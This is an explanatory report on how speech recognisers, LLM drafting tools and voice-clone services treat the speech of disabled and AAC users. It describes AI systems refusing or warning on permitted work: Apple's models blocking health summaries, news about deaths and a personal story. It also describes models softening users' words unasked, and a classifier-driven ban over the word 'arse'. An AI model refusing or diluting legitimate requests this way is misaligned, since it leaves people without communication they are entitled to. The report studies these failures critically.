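*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of dysarthria, which is speech slurred by weak or poorly controlled muscles. The eight speakers had cerebral palsy or ALS, and the services were not adapted to any of them. Toyin and colleagues ran 11 freely available recognisers, also without adaptation, on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stammer. The last column below is a rough calculation that treats each word as an independent chance of error.

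| Speech | Word error rate of the best systems | Ten-word sentences with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Mild dysarthria | 1–2% | 82–90% |
| Stammering | 13.85% | about 23% |
| Severe dysarthria | over 51% | under 0.1% |

Real errors tend to cluster, so more sentences would have no errors than the last column suggests. The dysarthria figures also come from only two people with mild dysarthria and four with severe, and the services have changed since the test. The gap between mild and severe is still too wide to put down to chance, so whether dictation works for dysarthric speech depends on the speaker.

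For stammering, the score also depends on what counts as correct. The 13.85% came from comparing the transcript with what the speaker meant to say, leaving out repetitions. The same system scored 21.95% when its transcript was compared with every sound the speaker made, and a different system came first with 17.2%. Azure's formatting is based on the assumption that users want repetitions removed. This is usually true of someone dictating an email, but a therapist recording how a client stammers needs them kept.

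Recognition of dysarthric speech has improved, but more slowly than recognition of other speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that from 2008 to 2023 the lowest error rates fell threefold for dysarthric speakers and fivefold for everyone else. Telling a model about the speaker's condition barely helps, according to *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026). One of the models tested did equally well with correct and incorrect clinical details.

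Training on the person's own voice works better, but it takes them a lot of work. The single speaker in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) read fairy tales aloud for 92 hours, with considerable breaks because recording took so much effort. The speaker then used the adapted recogniser in daily life and supplied another 8.8 hours of speech by correcting its mistakes in an app.

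Recognisers also add words. In clips with particular kinds of stammering, the system that best transcribed intended speech made 112 insertions, nearly as many as its 115 substitutions. When transcribing severely dysarthric speech, some of the services Alsayegh and Masood tested switched to another language. Instructing OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly by stopping these switches.

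The best-known study of invented text is *Careless Whisper*, which Allison Koenecke and colleagues published in 2024. They ran Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, and about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about people. Whisper invented text more often in recordings with longer silences, and people with aphasia pause more. The tests date from 2023, so the rate may not hold for current recognisers.

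It can be hard to tell from outside whether a wrong word is an error or deliberate. In 2025, people who said "racist" to their iPhones briefly saw "Trump" before the phone corrected itself. Apple blamed the recognition model, but Infopackets' *iPhone Dictation Replaces 'Racist' with 'Trump'* cites a speech recognition expert who found that explanation implausible. On Azure, a developer can usually find out by comparing the display text with the unfiltered version, but the person dictating normally sees only the display text.

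### When a misheard word sets off another filter

A speech recognition error can turn a harmless sentence into one that a filter will block. The first such filter may be part of the speech recogniser itself. DeepL warns that its software sometimes mishears names and technical terms as offensive words and then masks them. The speaker may see asterisks in place of a colleague's surname, with no way of knowing what word the software detected.

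The text may then go to an LLM. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that passes unclear speech through a version of Whisper and sends the result to GPT-4o. In the paper's example, a man with dysarthria says "I want to eat pizza", the recogniser produces something like "A wuand…a…izza", and GPT-4o offers four possible readings. The app instructs GPT-4o to "not censor inappropriate language to respect the words of the speaker". This is a sensible precaution against the model toning down what it receives, but it cannot switch off any separate filter that the model's provider runs or help the model determine whether a garbled obscenity was intended.

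Suppose the provider also screens messages for threats. "Bullet" is more likely than "bully" to raise a classifier's score. If the recogniser mishears "bully" as "bullet" and the classifier blocks the message, a teenager trying to report a bully learns only that the service refused it. She may conclude that the service doesn't allow complaints about bullying, and rewording the complaint won't help if the recogniser makes the same mistake again. If the provider counts violations, it records this one on her account.

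By Koenecke's figures, 1% of transcripts contain invented text and 38% of that is harmful, so about four transcripts in 1,000 contain something harmful that the speaker did not say. At that rate, a person who dictated 400 passages a day would get one or two such transcripts daily, though many would not contain the kind of harm a filter looks for.

The system in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) trains and runs on hardware the user controls, much as Harrell's decoder runs in his home. It can still mishear "bully", but no provider screens the text unless the user sends it to another service.

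### Obscenities the speaker never said

People have good reason to want masking, because phones can insert obscenities they didn't intend. In the forum thread *Is there a way to tell autocorrect you don't want it to*, an iPhone owner dictated that a printer "has to fuss with it a bit", and the phone changed "fuss" to an obscenity. The owner corrected it, but the phone changed it back just before the message was sent. A father wrote to the help site MacMost after "Buck up there sweetheart", meant for his daughter, also came out with an obscenity, though he did not say whether he had dictated it. People with slurred speech have this problem more often, because recognisers get more of their words wrong and they may find it harder to correct the text before it is sent.

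But masking would not have restored "buck". The daughter would have received asterisks followed by "up there sweetheart", which is little better. MacMost mentioned the iPhone's asterisk setting in its answer, but said it would not solve this problem and advised checking messages before sending them.

Masking can mostly catch errors or mostly hide intended words, depending on how often the speaker swears. In Strickler's figures, one word in 200 is a swear word. At that rate, if a recogniser outputs an obscenity the speaker didn't say once in every 5,000 words (a hypothetical figure), masking hides 25 intended swear words for each mistaken one. For someone who never swears, every masked word would be an error.

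A setting that the user controls therefore addresses most of the reasons for masking, provided the user can reach it. Voice access comes close to meeting that condition, since its users can operate menus by speaking. But a single switch doesn't suit somebody who wants masking in emails to an employer and not in texts to a partner, and the driver on Google's forum was asking for something quicker.

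The default setting matters because many people never open the settings. Leaving the filter off by default seems better for users who cannot type. They can see an unwanted obscenity on the screen and delete it with a command or two, whereas recovering a masked word can take six or more. The argument is weaker for an app that speaks each sentence aloud as soon as it recognises it, because the listener hears the obscenity before the user can delete it.

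## Language models that draft the user's sentences

A drafting tool may start with two keywords or a few initials, and the language model supplies the rest. This leaves far more room for the developers' idea of acceptable language to shape the sentence than in dictation, which starts with words somebody has spoken.

### From two keywords to a sentence

An LLM drafts text much as word prediction does, but it chooses each likely next word itself until the sentence is finished. To turn keywords into a sentence, an app places them inside instructions that the user normally doesn't see. For the woman who enters "hoist hurting", the app might tell the model to write a short sentence, containing both words, that she could say to her carer. Weinberg's tool instead continued the opening of a message. Shanqing Cai and colleagues at Google (2022) used a model to expand initials, guided by the conversation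 so far. With a system like theirs, the woman could enter "tbhihma" for "this bloody hoist is hurting me again", which takes seven selections instead of 37. If the model expands the "b" to "big", she has to correct the sentence or leave it as it is.

Frisch and colleagues call whole-sentence guesses "big swing" predictions. They expect people to accept more of them as they tire, and suggest that software could offer more of them then. This would save effort, but users would get the most machine-written text when they are least able to check it. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, point out that an LLM produces text that statistically resembles a response but may not match what the user means. The mismatch is worst when the user wants to say something unlikely, and they note that AAC users tend to have unusual vocabularies. Niemeijer himself runs an AAC company, AssistiveWare.

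Safety training shifts the probabilities further. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate samples of the model's output, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In the textbook version, training multiplies each sentence's original probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the rating, and β controls how far training can move the model from where it started. Suppose that β is 1, that raters prefer mild language, and that only three sentences are possible:

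| Sentence | Before training | Rating | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| This bloody hoist is hurting me again. | 50% | 0 | 18% |
| The hoist is hurting me again. | 30% | 1 | 29% |
| The hoist is a little uncomfortable. | 20% | 2 | 53% |

The mildest sentence goes from least likely to most likely. The woman can still pick the first sentence if the app shows all three, but if it shows only one, she will usually get a complaint that doesn't mention the pain. The figures are invented, and raters who rewarded faithfulness to the user's keywords could have the opposite effect on the model.

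### Refusals and warnings

Safety training can make a language model soften the user's wording, leave out a suggestion, refuse to write the message, or show a warning in its place. Most documented cases come from general writing software rather than augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) software. Cases involving Apple's language model are unusually public because the model is built into iPhones and Macs, other companies can use it in their apps, and those companies' developers complain on open forums.

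Apple's Writing Tools rewrite text that the user has selected. In 2024 a test version displayed a warning when the text contained swear words or mentioned drugs or violence, but still offered a rewrite, according to Digital Watch's *AI writing tools in Apple's iOS 18.1 come with content restrictions*. In January 2026 a Mac owner, woolypants, complained in *writing tools are basically useless* of getting such a warning about 90% of the time, including when trying to shorten a social media post. Another forum member replied that they rarely saw it and that clicking "Continue" produces the rewrite anyway. That takes a second with a mouse, but someone who uses switch scanning has to wait for the scan to reach one more button while the conversation moves on. These accounts may be out of date, since Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve and summarise content on Mac* now directs people with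 its newer Siri AI to separate instructions.

A warning can work as a refusal if the writer takes it for one. In *Apple intelligence "writing tools aren't designed to work with this type of content"* (2024), an iPhone owner asked for a "friendly" version of a two-page story about a first relationship and got only the notice in the title. The owner guessed that four or five "red flag words" had triggered the notice and replaced them, and the tool then worked. Perhaps a "Continue" button would have produced the friendly version without these changes to the story.

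Developers report clearer refusals. One makes a health app that summarises people's own glucose and menstrual cycle data. In a forum post titled *Foundation Models*, after Apple's toolkit, the developer wrote that the summaries had worked since early 2026 but that a test version of iOS 27 refused them all. The app was already using a relaxed setting, which the developers' guide *Safety and Best Practices* says is for summarising and rephrasing what a user has written, even when it is sensitive. That setting affects only the outer filter, so the model itself can still refuse.

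When the model itself refuses, the refusal may look like any other output. The developer of a news app wrote in *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text* that this was worse than being blocked by the filter, because the filter reports an error. Without that error, the app has to search the reply to tell whether it is a summary or a refusal. An AAC app would have to make the same check before speaking a reply aloud.

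Apple's relaxed setting treats reworking someone's own text differently from answering a question, which is the distinction speech devices need. But it seems to cover only plain text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the maker of a snooker app reported that the default filter blocked "Tell me about Judd Trump", a question about a professional player. The relaxed setting fixed this for plain text but not when the app needed the answer in a fixed structure. An AAC app that needed three separate suggestions for three buttons would probably request a fixed structure too, and so would fall under the stricter filter.

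In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple engineer suggested "removing words that are potentially sensitive or unsafe". This is reasonable advice for a programmer testing a prompt, but someone trying to tell a nurse where it hurts may need those words. Filters can also defeat other safety measures. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, an app's maker reports that its check for users in deep distress failed because the filter blocked the answer.

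### Writing pulled toward convention

Softening is harder to document than refusal because the user sees a fluent sentence rather than an error message. The best recent evidence concerns autistic people, most of whom were presumably typing for themselves. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,013 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, leaving 3,984, and sorted what self-identified autistic users said into themes.

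One user wanted to tell a colleague, in effect, that three messages in a week had produced only a vague promise and that customers were furious. In ChatGPT's version, as the user quoted it, the user said their own part of the system was working and asked the colleague to take the lead. This version left out the user's anger and the three ignored messages, which the colleague might have needed to know about.

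This user was pleased with the result. Others also valued having blunt drafts padded, because it protected them at work and spared them the effort of masking (suppressing autistic traits to fit in). But another could no longer send an email without running it through ChatGPT first, and called this the "ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues conclude that everyday use of ChatGPT favours the professional norms of non-autistic people over autistic ways of writing.

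These findings do not show how common this is, because they are reported as themes rather than counts, and people who post about ChatGPT are not typical of those who use it. The posts show the model softening text when users asked it to adjust their tone, but not that it does so unprompted. The developers of the speech app that told GPT-4o not to censor its user evidently expected it to soften text even when no one asked.

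### What AAC users did with drafts

*The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies in which AAC users tried live suggestions from an LLM. Twelve people used them to extend short replies, answer questions about their lives and ask for help. Borgula (2023), in *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*, calls the prototype Speech Macros. Participants believed the generated phrases could save them time and physical and mental effort, but felt the phrases should reflect their own style. The study is early evidence about what AAC users want, but its models are several generations old, and the participants' belief that the phrases could save time does not show that they did.

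Users want suggestions in their own style partly so that they don't have to edit them. *SocializeChat* (2025), which describes a tool that suggests sentences from a user's memories, observes that AI-supported AAC offers largely the same wording for every listener. Users therefore keep changing it, which tires people with motor impairments. A model that always returns the polite version gives them more to edit when they are talking to a friend.

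Humour is a hard test for these systems because jokes depend on timing and are often rude. For *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg and four colleagues interviewed seven AAC users and then had five of them try four joke-writing interfaces. All four interfaces listened to the conversation and used an LLM to suggest remarks. In one, the user picked out parts of the transcript to joke about. In another, the software offered the joke it ranked highest. A third spoke a suggestion aloud as soon as the user clicked it, so a user who got a watered-down joke had to either use it unedited or skip it.

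The paper's main finding is that AAC users will give up some control when timing is critical, but the evidence is thin. Four people tried the fully automatic interface, and two liked it best for its simplicity. A third asked for at least 24 new suggestions and used three, editing each one. The fourth ignored the suggestions, probably because his eye-gaze keyboard covered them. The interface that let people choose from the transcript scored best on both timing and matching what they meant.

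The woman who used the controls least let the software answer a question about pineapple on pizza with a joke about a "funky dance party" in the mouth. She later said that the AI had matched her intentions "and also influenced it". She asked for an adult version and a child version of the tool. In the interviews, another user wanted "your mama" jokes, which a filter built to catch insults would have trouble with because their humor depends on the insult.

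### Tobias Weinberg's 19,764 messages

The longest record of drafting in daily life is Weinberg's study of himself. From November 2024 to May 2025, he typed everything he said face to face into an app that he and his colleagues had built, usually showing people the screen instead of having the app speak. The 19,764 messages averaged 8.5 words. Weinberg and colleagues then used them to adapt OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini for about $120. He used the adapted model from June to August 2025.

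The logging changed how he talked before any model existed to make suggestions. Within two weeks he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. With close friends he sometimes caught himself thinking, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me." When he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app to avoid leaving a record.

That is one man's diary, but it fits what other users say. Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024), in *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, interviewed 12 autistic adults who use AAC, most of them part-time. None would accept word-for-word logging that was always on, and half rejected automatic personalisation altogether. Some worried that logs might reach people with power over them. Training on what the user says is the surest way to make drafts sound like the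 user, but people who know they are supplying training data may stop talking like themselves.

Before training, the team removed messages that Weinberg did not want to disclose and ran the rest through standard software for detecting toxic text, which removed 269 more. The paper gives one example of these, "It's not just bull\*\*\*t I wrote", which contains a swear word but does not insult anyone.

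The software flagged 269 of his 19,764 messages, or 1.4%. Over seven months, or about 212 days, that is about 1.3 messages a day. If the filter had acted on his live speech, it would have stopped him that often. But he had already shown every flagged message to somebody, and the filter decided only what the model would learn from.

The figure would probably be higher for uncensored speech. At 8.5 words each, the messages contain about 168,000 words. If one word in 200 were a swear word, as Strickler's figures for ordinary speech suggest, there would be about 840 swear words, or about three for every message the software removed. The gap could be because Weinberg censored himself, because the software let mild words through, or because he swears less than average.

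He also wanted the filter for his own reasons. He was more cautious about what the training data contained because it had to go to OpenAI's servers, and he did not trust a model to judge when profanity or dark humour would be appropriate. He wanted to keep that decision for himself, and he could still type any word he liked. The paper presents this as a way of keeping control, which seems right, but it also says that the resulting "well-behaved" model reflected only part of him. A user who had never seen the training data would have been given the same model without choosing it.

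The model wrote little of what he said. He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. Most often he took a single word, though one suggestion was 55 words long. If his messages were as long as before, the model supplied about 2% of his words. He composed messages with accepted suggestions at 41.7 words a minute and others at 31.4, but the speeds varied enormously and he took suggestions mainly when they fitted, so the difference is weak evidence of the average benefit.

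Some of the model's suggestions matched the way the user talks impressively well. It switched between English and Argentine Spanish as he does, and casually defined a knish as he would have. He accepted nine suggestions in full at a research meeting. When he was helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 and accepted two, and during a rushed couple of hours at an airport he rejected all 130.

The model embarrassed the user in ways a profanity filter would not have prevented. It brought up his religious background in introductions at work, and completed a story about his family with details he had mentioned only once or twice. Friends who read his screen as he typed sometimes took the grey suggested text for his own words. One told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

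### Why classifiers flag talk about disability

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Suppose a word for a disability appears in 2 of every 1,000 harmless comments and 10 of every 1,000 toxic ones, because people use it as an insult. Seeing the word then multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by five. If one comment in ten is toxic overall, the probability rises from 10% to about 36%. A classifier that relied on the word alone would raise its estimate by the same amount when a writer used the word to describe herself. Modern classifiers weigh the whole sentence, but they can still pick up the association.

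Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google measured the effect in 2020 with Perspective, a Google service that scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a blind person" 0.39, and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked the last sentence. The training material was one likely cause. In a large set of labelled comments, those that mentioned mental illness also tended to be about gun violence, homelessness or drug addiction.

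Those scores are out of date, but the problem has persisted. In *Automated Ableism* (2023), Pranav Venkit, Mukund Srinath and Shomir Wilson tested four sentiment tools and two versions of a toxicity classifier. All six showed a statistically significant bias against sentences about disabled people. In 2025, Mahika Phutane and colleagues studied the opposite error by collecting 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people and comparing AI ratings with those of disabled readers. The AI systems, which included toxicity classifiers and LLMs, rated the comments as less toxic than the disabled readers did. So a filter may flag a woman's mention of her own disability but allow a stranger's condescending reply to her.

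AAC users have more reason than most people to mention disability, pain and their bodies. The paper does not sort Weinberg's 269 messages by subject, so the number that mentioned these topics is unknown.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. For *OR-Bench* (2025), Justin Cui and colleagues used language models to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and to check that the results were harmless. They produced 80,000 such requests and tested 32 models. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). The team designed the harmless requests to provoke refusals, so the results are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often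 an ordinary user would be refused.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers meant to stop people extracting dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic. In January 2026, it reported 0.05% for a successor. If Casey Harrell's 412 sentences a day had passed through such classifiers, he would have lost about three sentences every two days at the first rate and about one every five days at the second. Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow set of dangers, though, and a filter for swearing, sex or violence would catch far more of what people say at home.

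Refusals also cluster, which an average failure rate doesn't show. The health app lost every summary at once, while somebody using the same phone for recipes would have noticed nothing. In a 2025 thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer reported that Apple's filter rejected "any news article about someone dying". If that is even roughly right, a drafting tool built on the same model might work well most of the time and fail when its user needs to write about a death. In a 2026 thread, *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, another developer reported that requests which had worked two weeks earlier now failed, although the app was using the relaxed setting. These are anecdotes from people with a grievance, and most concern test software. But for a user who depends on drafting, the failure rate on the subject she needs today matters more than the average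 across all users.

### The case for filtering suggestions

A bad suggestion can do harm that a typed word cannot, because the user never chose it. Eye-gaze and switch users sometimes select things by accident, and in the joke interface that spoke on a click, listeners would have heard the mistake at once. When a manager is reading the screen, a vulgar suggestion does damage even if the user rejects it. Some users cannot check a draft. Zisk and Niemeijer note that schools do not consistently teach AAC users to read and write, and that someone still learning may not be able to tell whether a sentence is close enough to what they meant. Martin and Nagalakshmi also heard a complaint about predictions that were wrong for the social setting. Users who already have to persuade strangers that they are competent have good reason to fear that an obscenity they didn't write will be spoken in their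 voice.

Judging by Weinberg's numbers, filtering only the suggestions would have affected him very little. If a filter had flagged the same 1.4% of his language during the three months of use, it would have withheld about two of the 153 suggestions he accepted, whereas filtering everything he said would have stopped about 89 messages.

But Weinberg types at more than 30 words a minute, so he can write whatever the model leaves out. A user who types 2 words a minute would need over four minutes to type a message of his average length in full, and she may depend on suggestions for most of what she says. If a word never appears in a draft, she may not be able to say it in time. Users like her also have the highest risk of selecting something by accident, so no single setting suits everyone who types slowly. Offering an adult version and a child version, as the woman in the joke study requested,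 would at least leave the choice to the person affected by the mistakes.

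## Synthetic voices and the banning of accounts

Saying a finished sentence aloud is a simpler job than drafting it. The company that supplies the voice has less reason to interfere than a company that suggests wording, because the user has already chosen the words. Yet the best-known case of an AAC user getting into trouble over her language, which began with the word "arse", happened at the speaking stage.

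### Making a voice clone

People who expect to lose their speech can record phrases to play back later, which therapists call message banking. They can also use voice banking, in which they read a set script aloud and software uses the recording to build a synthetic voice that can say anything. With older forms of voice banking, the voice often sounded mechanical.

A speech model trained on recordings of many people can clone a new voice from a small sample, and the speaker doesn't have to read a script. For a quick clone, the software turns the sample into a set of numbers that guide the model when it reads text aloud. For a closer likeness, the company trains the model further on longer recordings. ElevenLabs, whose clones many people with motor neuron disease (MND) now use, offers both. *Voice banking services* (2025), a comparison chart from the MND Association, a British charity, gives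 the minimum as 30 seconds of speech for the quick clone and 10 minutes for the closer one. The Scott-Morgan Foundation's *ElevenLabs Voice Cloning FAQs*, which lists 2024 prices, gives 10 and 30 minutes respectively.

The recordings can be years old, so people can make a clone after losing their speech. *How AI Gave Me My Voice Back*, in Maclean's, describes how its writer collected old presentations and film festival interviews, which a friend edited into a 48-minute file. The clone was ready two days after the upload. On the first day, the writer typed in "everyday phrases, movie quotes and swear words".

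### A voice on the device or on a server

A banked voice usually sits on the user's own device, which generates the sound when she presses "speak". With an ElevenLabs clone, the app sends her text to the company's servers, which check her account, generate the audio and send it back. So she can lose the cloned voice if her connection drops, the servers fail, she uses up her monthly allowance, or the company objects to what she typed.

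Acapela's My-Own-Voice is one of the alternatives that work offline. Most of the details below come from the MND Association. The monthly limits come from the Scott-Morgan Foundation, which compares ElevenLabs with banked voices in general.

| | Acapela My-Own-Voice | ElevenLabs clone |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 50 phrases, read in 8 to 10 minutes | At least 10 minutes of any speech, old or new |
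| New sentences without internet | Yes | No, only phrases downloaded earlier |
| Price for a British user with MND | Free with the charity's funding, otherwise about £895, or £90 a year | Free |
| Monthly limit | None | 500,000 characters |

Acapela cannot block a user's sentences because it never receives them, though a user who pays by the year still depends on renewing. But the foundation describes banked voices as monotone and recognisably synthetic, and ElevenLabs clones as often indistinguishable from the person's natural voice. It recommends that people with ALS make both kinds of voice when they can.

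The monthly limit affects only heavy users. At five characters a word, Tobias Weinberg's typed conversation would have used about 120,000 characters a month, roughly a quarter of the allowance. Casey Harrell, at his rate of about 4,400 words a day, would have run out on the 23rd day of a month of daily use. In 2024 extra characters cost $0.24 per thousand. The foundation advises users to switch off extra billing to avoid charges, but a heavy user who did so would presumably lose the voice until the next month.

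### Joyce Esser and Jules Rodriguez

Joyce Esser lives in the UK and has MND. She used ElevenLabs to re-create her voice from old recordings and speaks by typing. Jessica Hamzelou reported her case in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2025, and the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted the main passages in *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025).

Esser typed a message for the clone to say to her husband: "Come on, Hunnie, get your arse in gear!!" She added a joke that she ought to put her own knickers on as well. A day later ElevenLabs warned her about inappropriate language and told her not to repeat it. The company then banned her. She said this happened the day after the warning and that "a human banned me". She contacted ElevenLabs, which apologised and reinstated her account.

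Hamzelou asked ElevenLabs for a reason. The company replied that it had no specific ban on swearing, and guessed that the remark had been read as a threat.

The guess is just about plausible. "Get your arse in gear" is an order that mentions a body part, and a classifier trained on abusive messages might give it a high score. But the warning, as Esser described it, was about inappropriate language, not threats, and nobody could feel threatened by the sentence about knickers. If a human moderator did read the message, they presumably saw the word "Hunnie" and banned her anyway. It is also unclear whether the ban was a second response to the same message or a response to something she said after the warning. The company could apparently offer only a guess, so either it had not recorded the reason or its spokesperson did not have it.

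The warning came a day later, so the clone had presumably already spoken both sentences. If so, the filter did not stop anyone from hearing them and only affected what Esser could say afterwards.

The ban took away the voice that sounded like her, but she could still communicate. She and Hamzelou used a mixture of email, speech, text-to-voice tools and a writing board, and she could presumably have used a stock voice at home. Somebody who types with her eyes might lose more, at least for a while, if she needed a carer to come and select another voice in the app.

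Jules Rodriguez, who lives in Miami and has ALS, also uses the company's technology. He had tried an older method of saving his voice and found the result unnatural, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює голоси людей, які більше не можуть говорити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Science News* podcast. When he first heard his ElevenLabs clone in June 2024, he felt like himself again, and his wife cried. Rodriguez performs comedy full of swearing in that voice, and Hamzelou reported that he had received no warning for it.

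His experience fits the company's statement that it does not ban swearing, since a simple list of forbidden words would surely have caught him before Esser. But his experience does not show that he was safe from the same mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one rude sentence in 1,000 (an invented rate). A comedian who performed 100 rude sentences would have about a 90% chance of never being flagged, while someone who said 20 a day at home would be flagged about once every 50 days. At rates like these, warnings would depend largely on luck, and neither user could have worked out what was allowed from the other's experience.

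Nobody seems to have published a second case like Esser's. According to MediaPost's *What Michael Caine And John Wayne Have In Common*, ElevenLabs' free programme had given voices to some 7,000 people by about the end of 2025, so if his were the only ban, the rate would be very low. But most people warned over a rude joke do not talk to a journalist, and only the company knows how many warnings it has sent.

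### Why voice companies screen words

ElevenLabs had good reason to monitor its customers. In January 2023, within days of it releasing a demonstration version, users of the forum 4chan were posting clips of synthetic celebrity voices speaking racist, sexist and homophobic slurs. Many of the posts mentioned ElevenLabs. According to The Vibes' *AI voice tool misused as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023), the company called it a "crazy weekend", acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and said it was rethinking its safeguards. Some 4chan users claimed that the company had already banned them.

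Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) described a doctored video of a CNN broadcast in which Joe Biden's mouth moved in time with fake audio. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, complained that the industry's approach seemed to be "let's put it on the internet and see what happens next".

A year later, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs, urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The company banned the account responsible and in February 2024 changed its policy on impersonating public figures, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*.

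The slurs on 4chan and the fake Biden call in New Hampshire both used a person's voice without consent. A content filter might have caught the slurs, but a profanity filter would not have caught the Biden call, and it would not catch a fraudster who rings a mother in her daughter's voice and asks for money. Esser's message, by contrast, was rude but honest about who was speaking.

Esser also lost her own voice when she was banned, whereas a banned robocaller loses a tool and can look for another.

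### Checking the voice and checking the words

ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes the company's current safeguards, some of which deal with whose voice is being used and others with what the voice says.

| Safeguard | What it checks | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Voice CAPTCHA | Whether the uploaded voice matches a live recording of the user | While the user is making the clone |
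| "No Go Voices" | Whether the voice belongs to a politician, celebrity or other high-risk person | While the user is making the clone |
| Automated moderation | Whether the content may break the rules | Before or after the clone speaks |
| Watermark and audio detector | Whether a recording came from ElevenLabs | After the recording exists |

In the Voice CAPTCHA, the user reads a newly generated script aloud, so a thief who has only old recordings of someone else should fail. An AAC user may also fail, because her voice today may not match recordings from before her illness or because she may be unable to read the script at all. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* recommends speaking in a similar style to the uploaded audio and reading each line only once, but this does little to help someone with slurred speech. A user who has run out of attempts can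 wait 24 hours or ask the support team to investigate.

TalkLink (2026), a New Zealand trust that helps people obtain communication aids, advises users whose voices have changed to get round this by requesting manual verification and uploading proof of identity, evidence of their condition and a signed consent form. This is tiresome, but they should only have to do it once per clone, whereas content moderation can affect every sentence they say with it.

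Content moderation is still useful alongside identity checks. A swindler can legitimately clone his own voice, or use a stock one, and have it read out a scam. The company says its automated systems look for scams and fraud, hate speech and child sexual exploitation, among other things. Proof of consent also shows only who owned the voice when the clone was made, and a relative who later picks up the device can make it say anything. A content filter would detect this only if the relative typed something alarming, and it would probably miss "Please transfer the money to my son".

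ElevenLabs can also trace audio back to the account that produced it, so if someone complains about a threatening call, the company can find the caller without having screened the sentence first. Tracing does little to help a person who has already lost their savings to a fraudster, but it suits a known customer speaking in her own voice to people who know her.

The company has information about these customers. According to the International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations' *Apply for an Elevenlabs Pro account via an Impact Partner* (2026), applicants for a free licence have to attach evidence of their condition and name a speech pathologist or other health professional. A moderator who could see that file would know why the account existed. It is not publicly known whether moderators do see it, or whether they saw anything of the kind in Esser's case.

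### What ElevenLabs' rules allow

ElevenLabs' current rules are dated 9 October 2026. Its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) covers people who use its voices through someone else's app, so it applies to a clone used inside AAC software such as Grid or Predictable. It also covers any offline or on-device use that the company has agreed to in writing. Phrases that an ordinary user downloads remain subject to the policy under ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. This holds even when the phrases are played offline, though the company would find it hard to enforce the policy against a sound file on someone's tablet.

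In its policy, the company promises to review possible violations in context, including the purpose of the content and the surrounding circumstances. This is a better standard than judging the words alone, and it would have favoured Esser, but the context is hard to get. A married couple were late getting ready, and the server had only the text. To learn more, a moderator would have to ask Esser or read more of her private conversation, and many users would dislike having their conversations read more than they dislike the filter.

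The company can also act against users who repeatedly try to get round the policy. This puts AAC users at risk, because rewording or respelling is the natural response when a device won't say something. Someone who typed "arrse" to get the word past a filter would be trying to communicate, but it could look like evasion in the company's records.

Users can appeal, and the company promises to explain how when it notifies them of a decision. It once made firmer promises to UK users. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024), which also covered the UK and were probably in force when the company banned Esser, allowed a suspension only if "objective factors" made a violation reasonably likely. The company also promised to give its reasons, and to restore access if the user showed that the suspension was unjustified. Esser got her account back, but she does not seem to have received a clear reason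 for the ban.

By August 2025, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2025), in a version posted on one of the company's test sites, no longer included those promises. It allowed suspension when a violation was reasonably likely "in our sole determination", wording the company still uses outside Europe. Outside Europe, ElevenLabs also disclaims responsibility for harm caused by losing access and limits its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the past year, whichever is greater. For someone on a free licence, the limit is $100, unless disability or consumer law gives her a stronger claim.

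### The free programme

ElevenLabs' *Restoring voices, restoring identity* advertises five-year renewable licences for people who lose their speech, and a plan to give one million people free access for life. There do not seem to be any special rules for these users. ElevenLabs' *Impact Program Terms of Service* (2026) apply only to participating organisations, leave the ordinary terms and use policy in force, and allow the company to end a licence at any time and for any reason.

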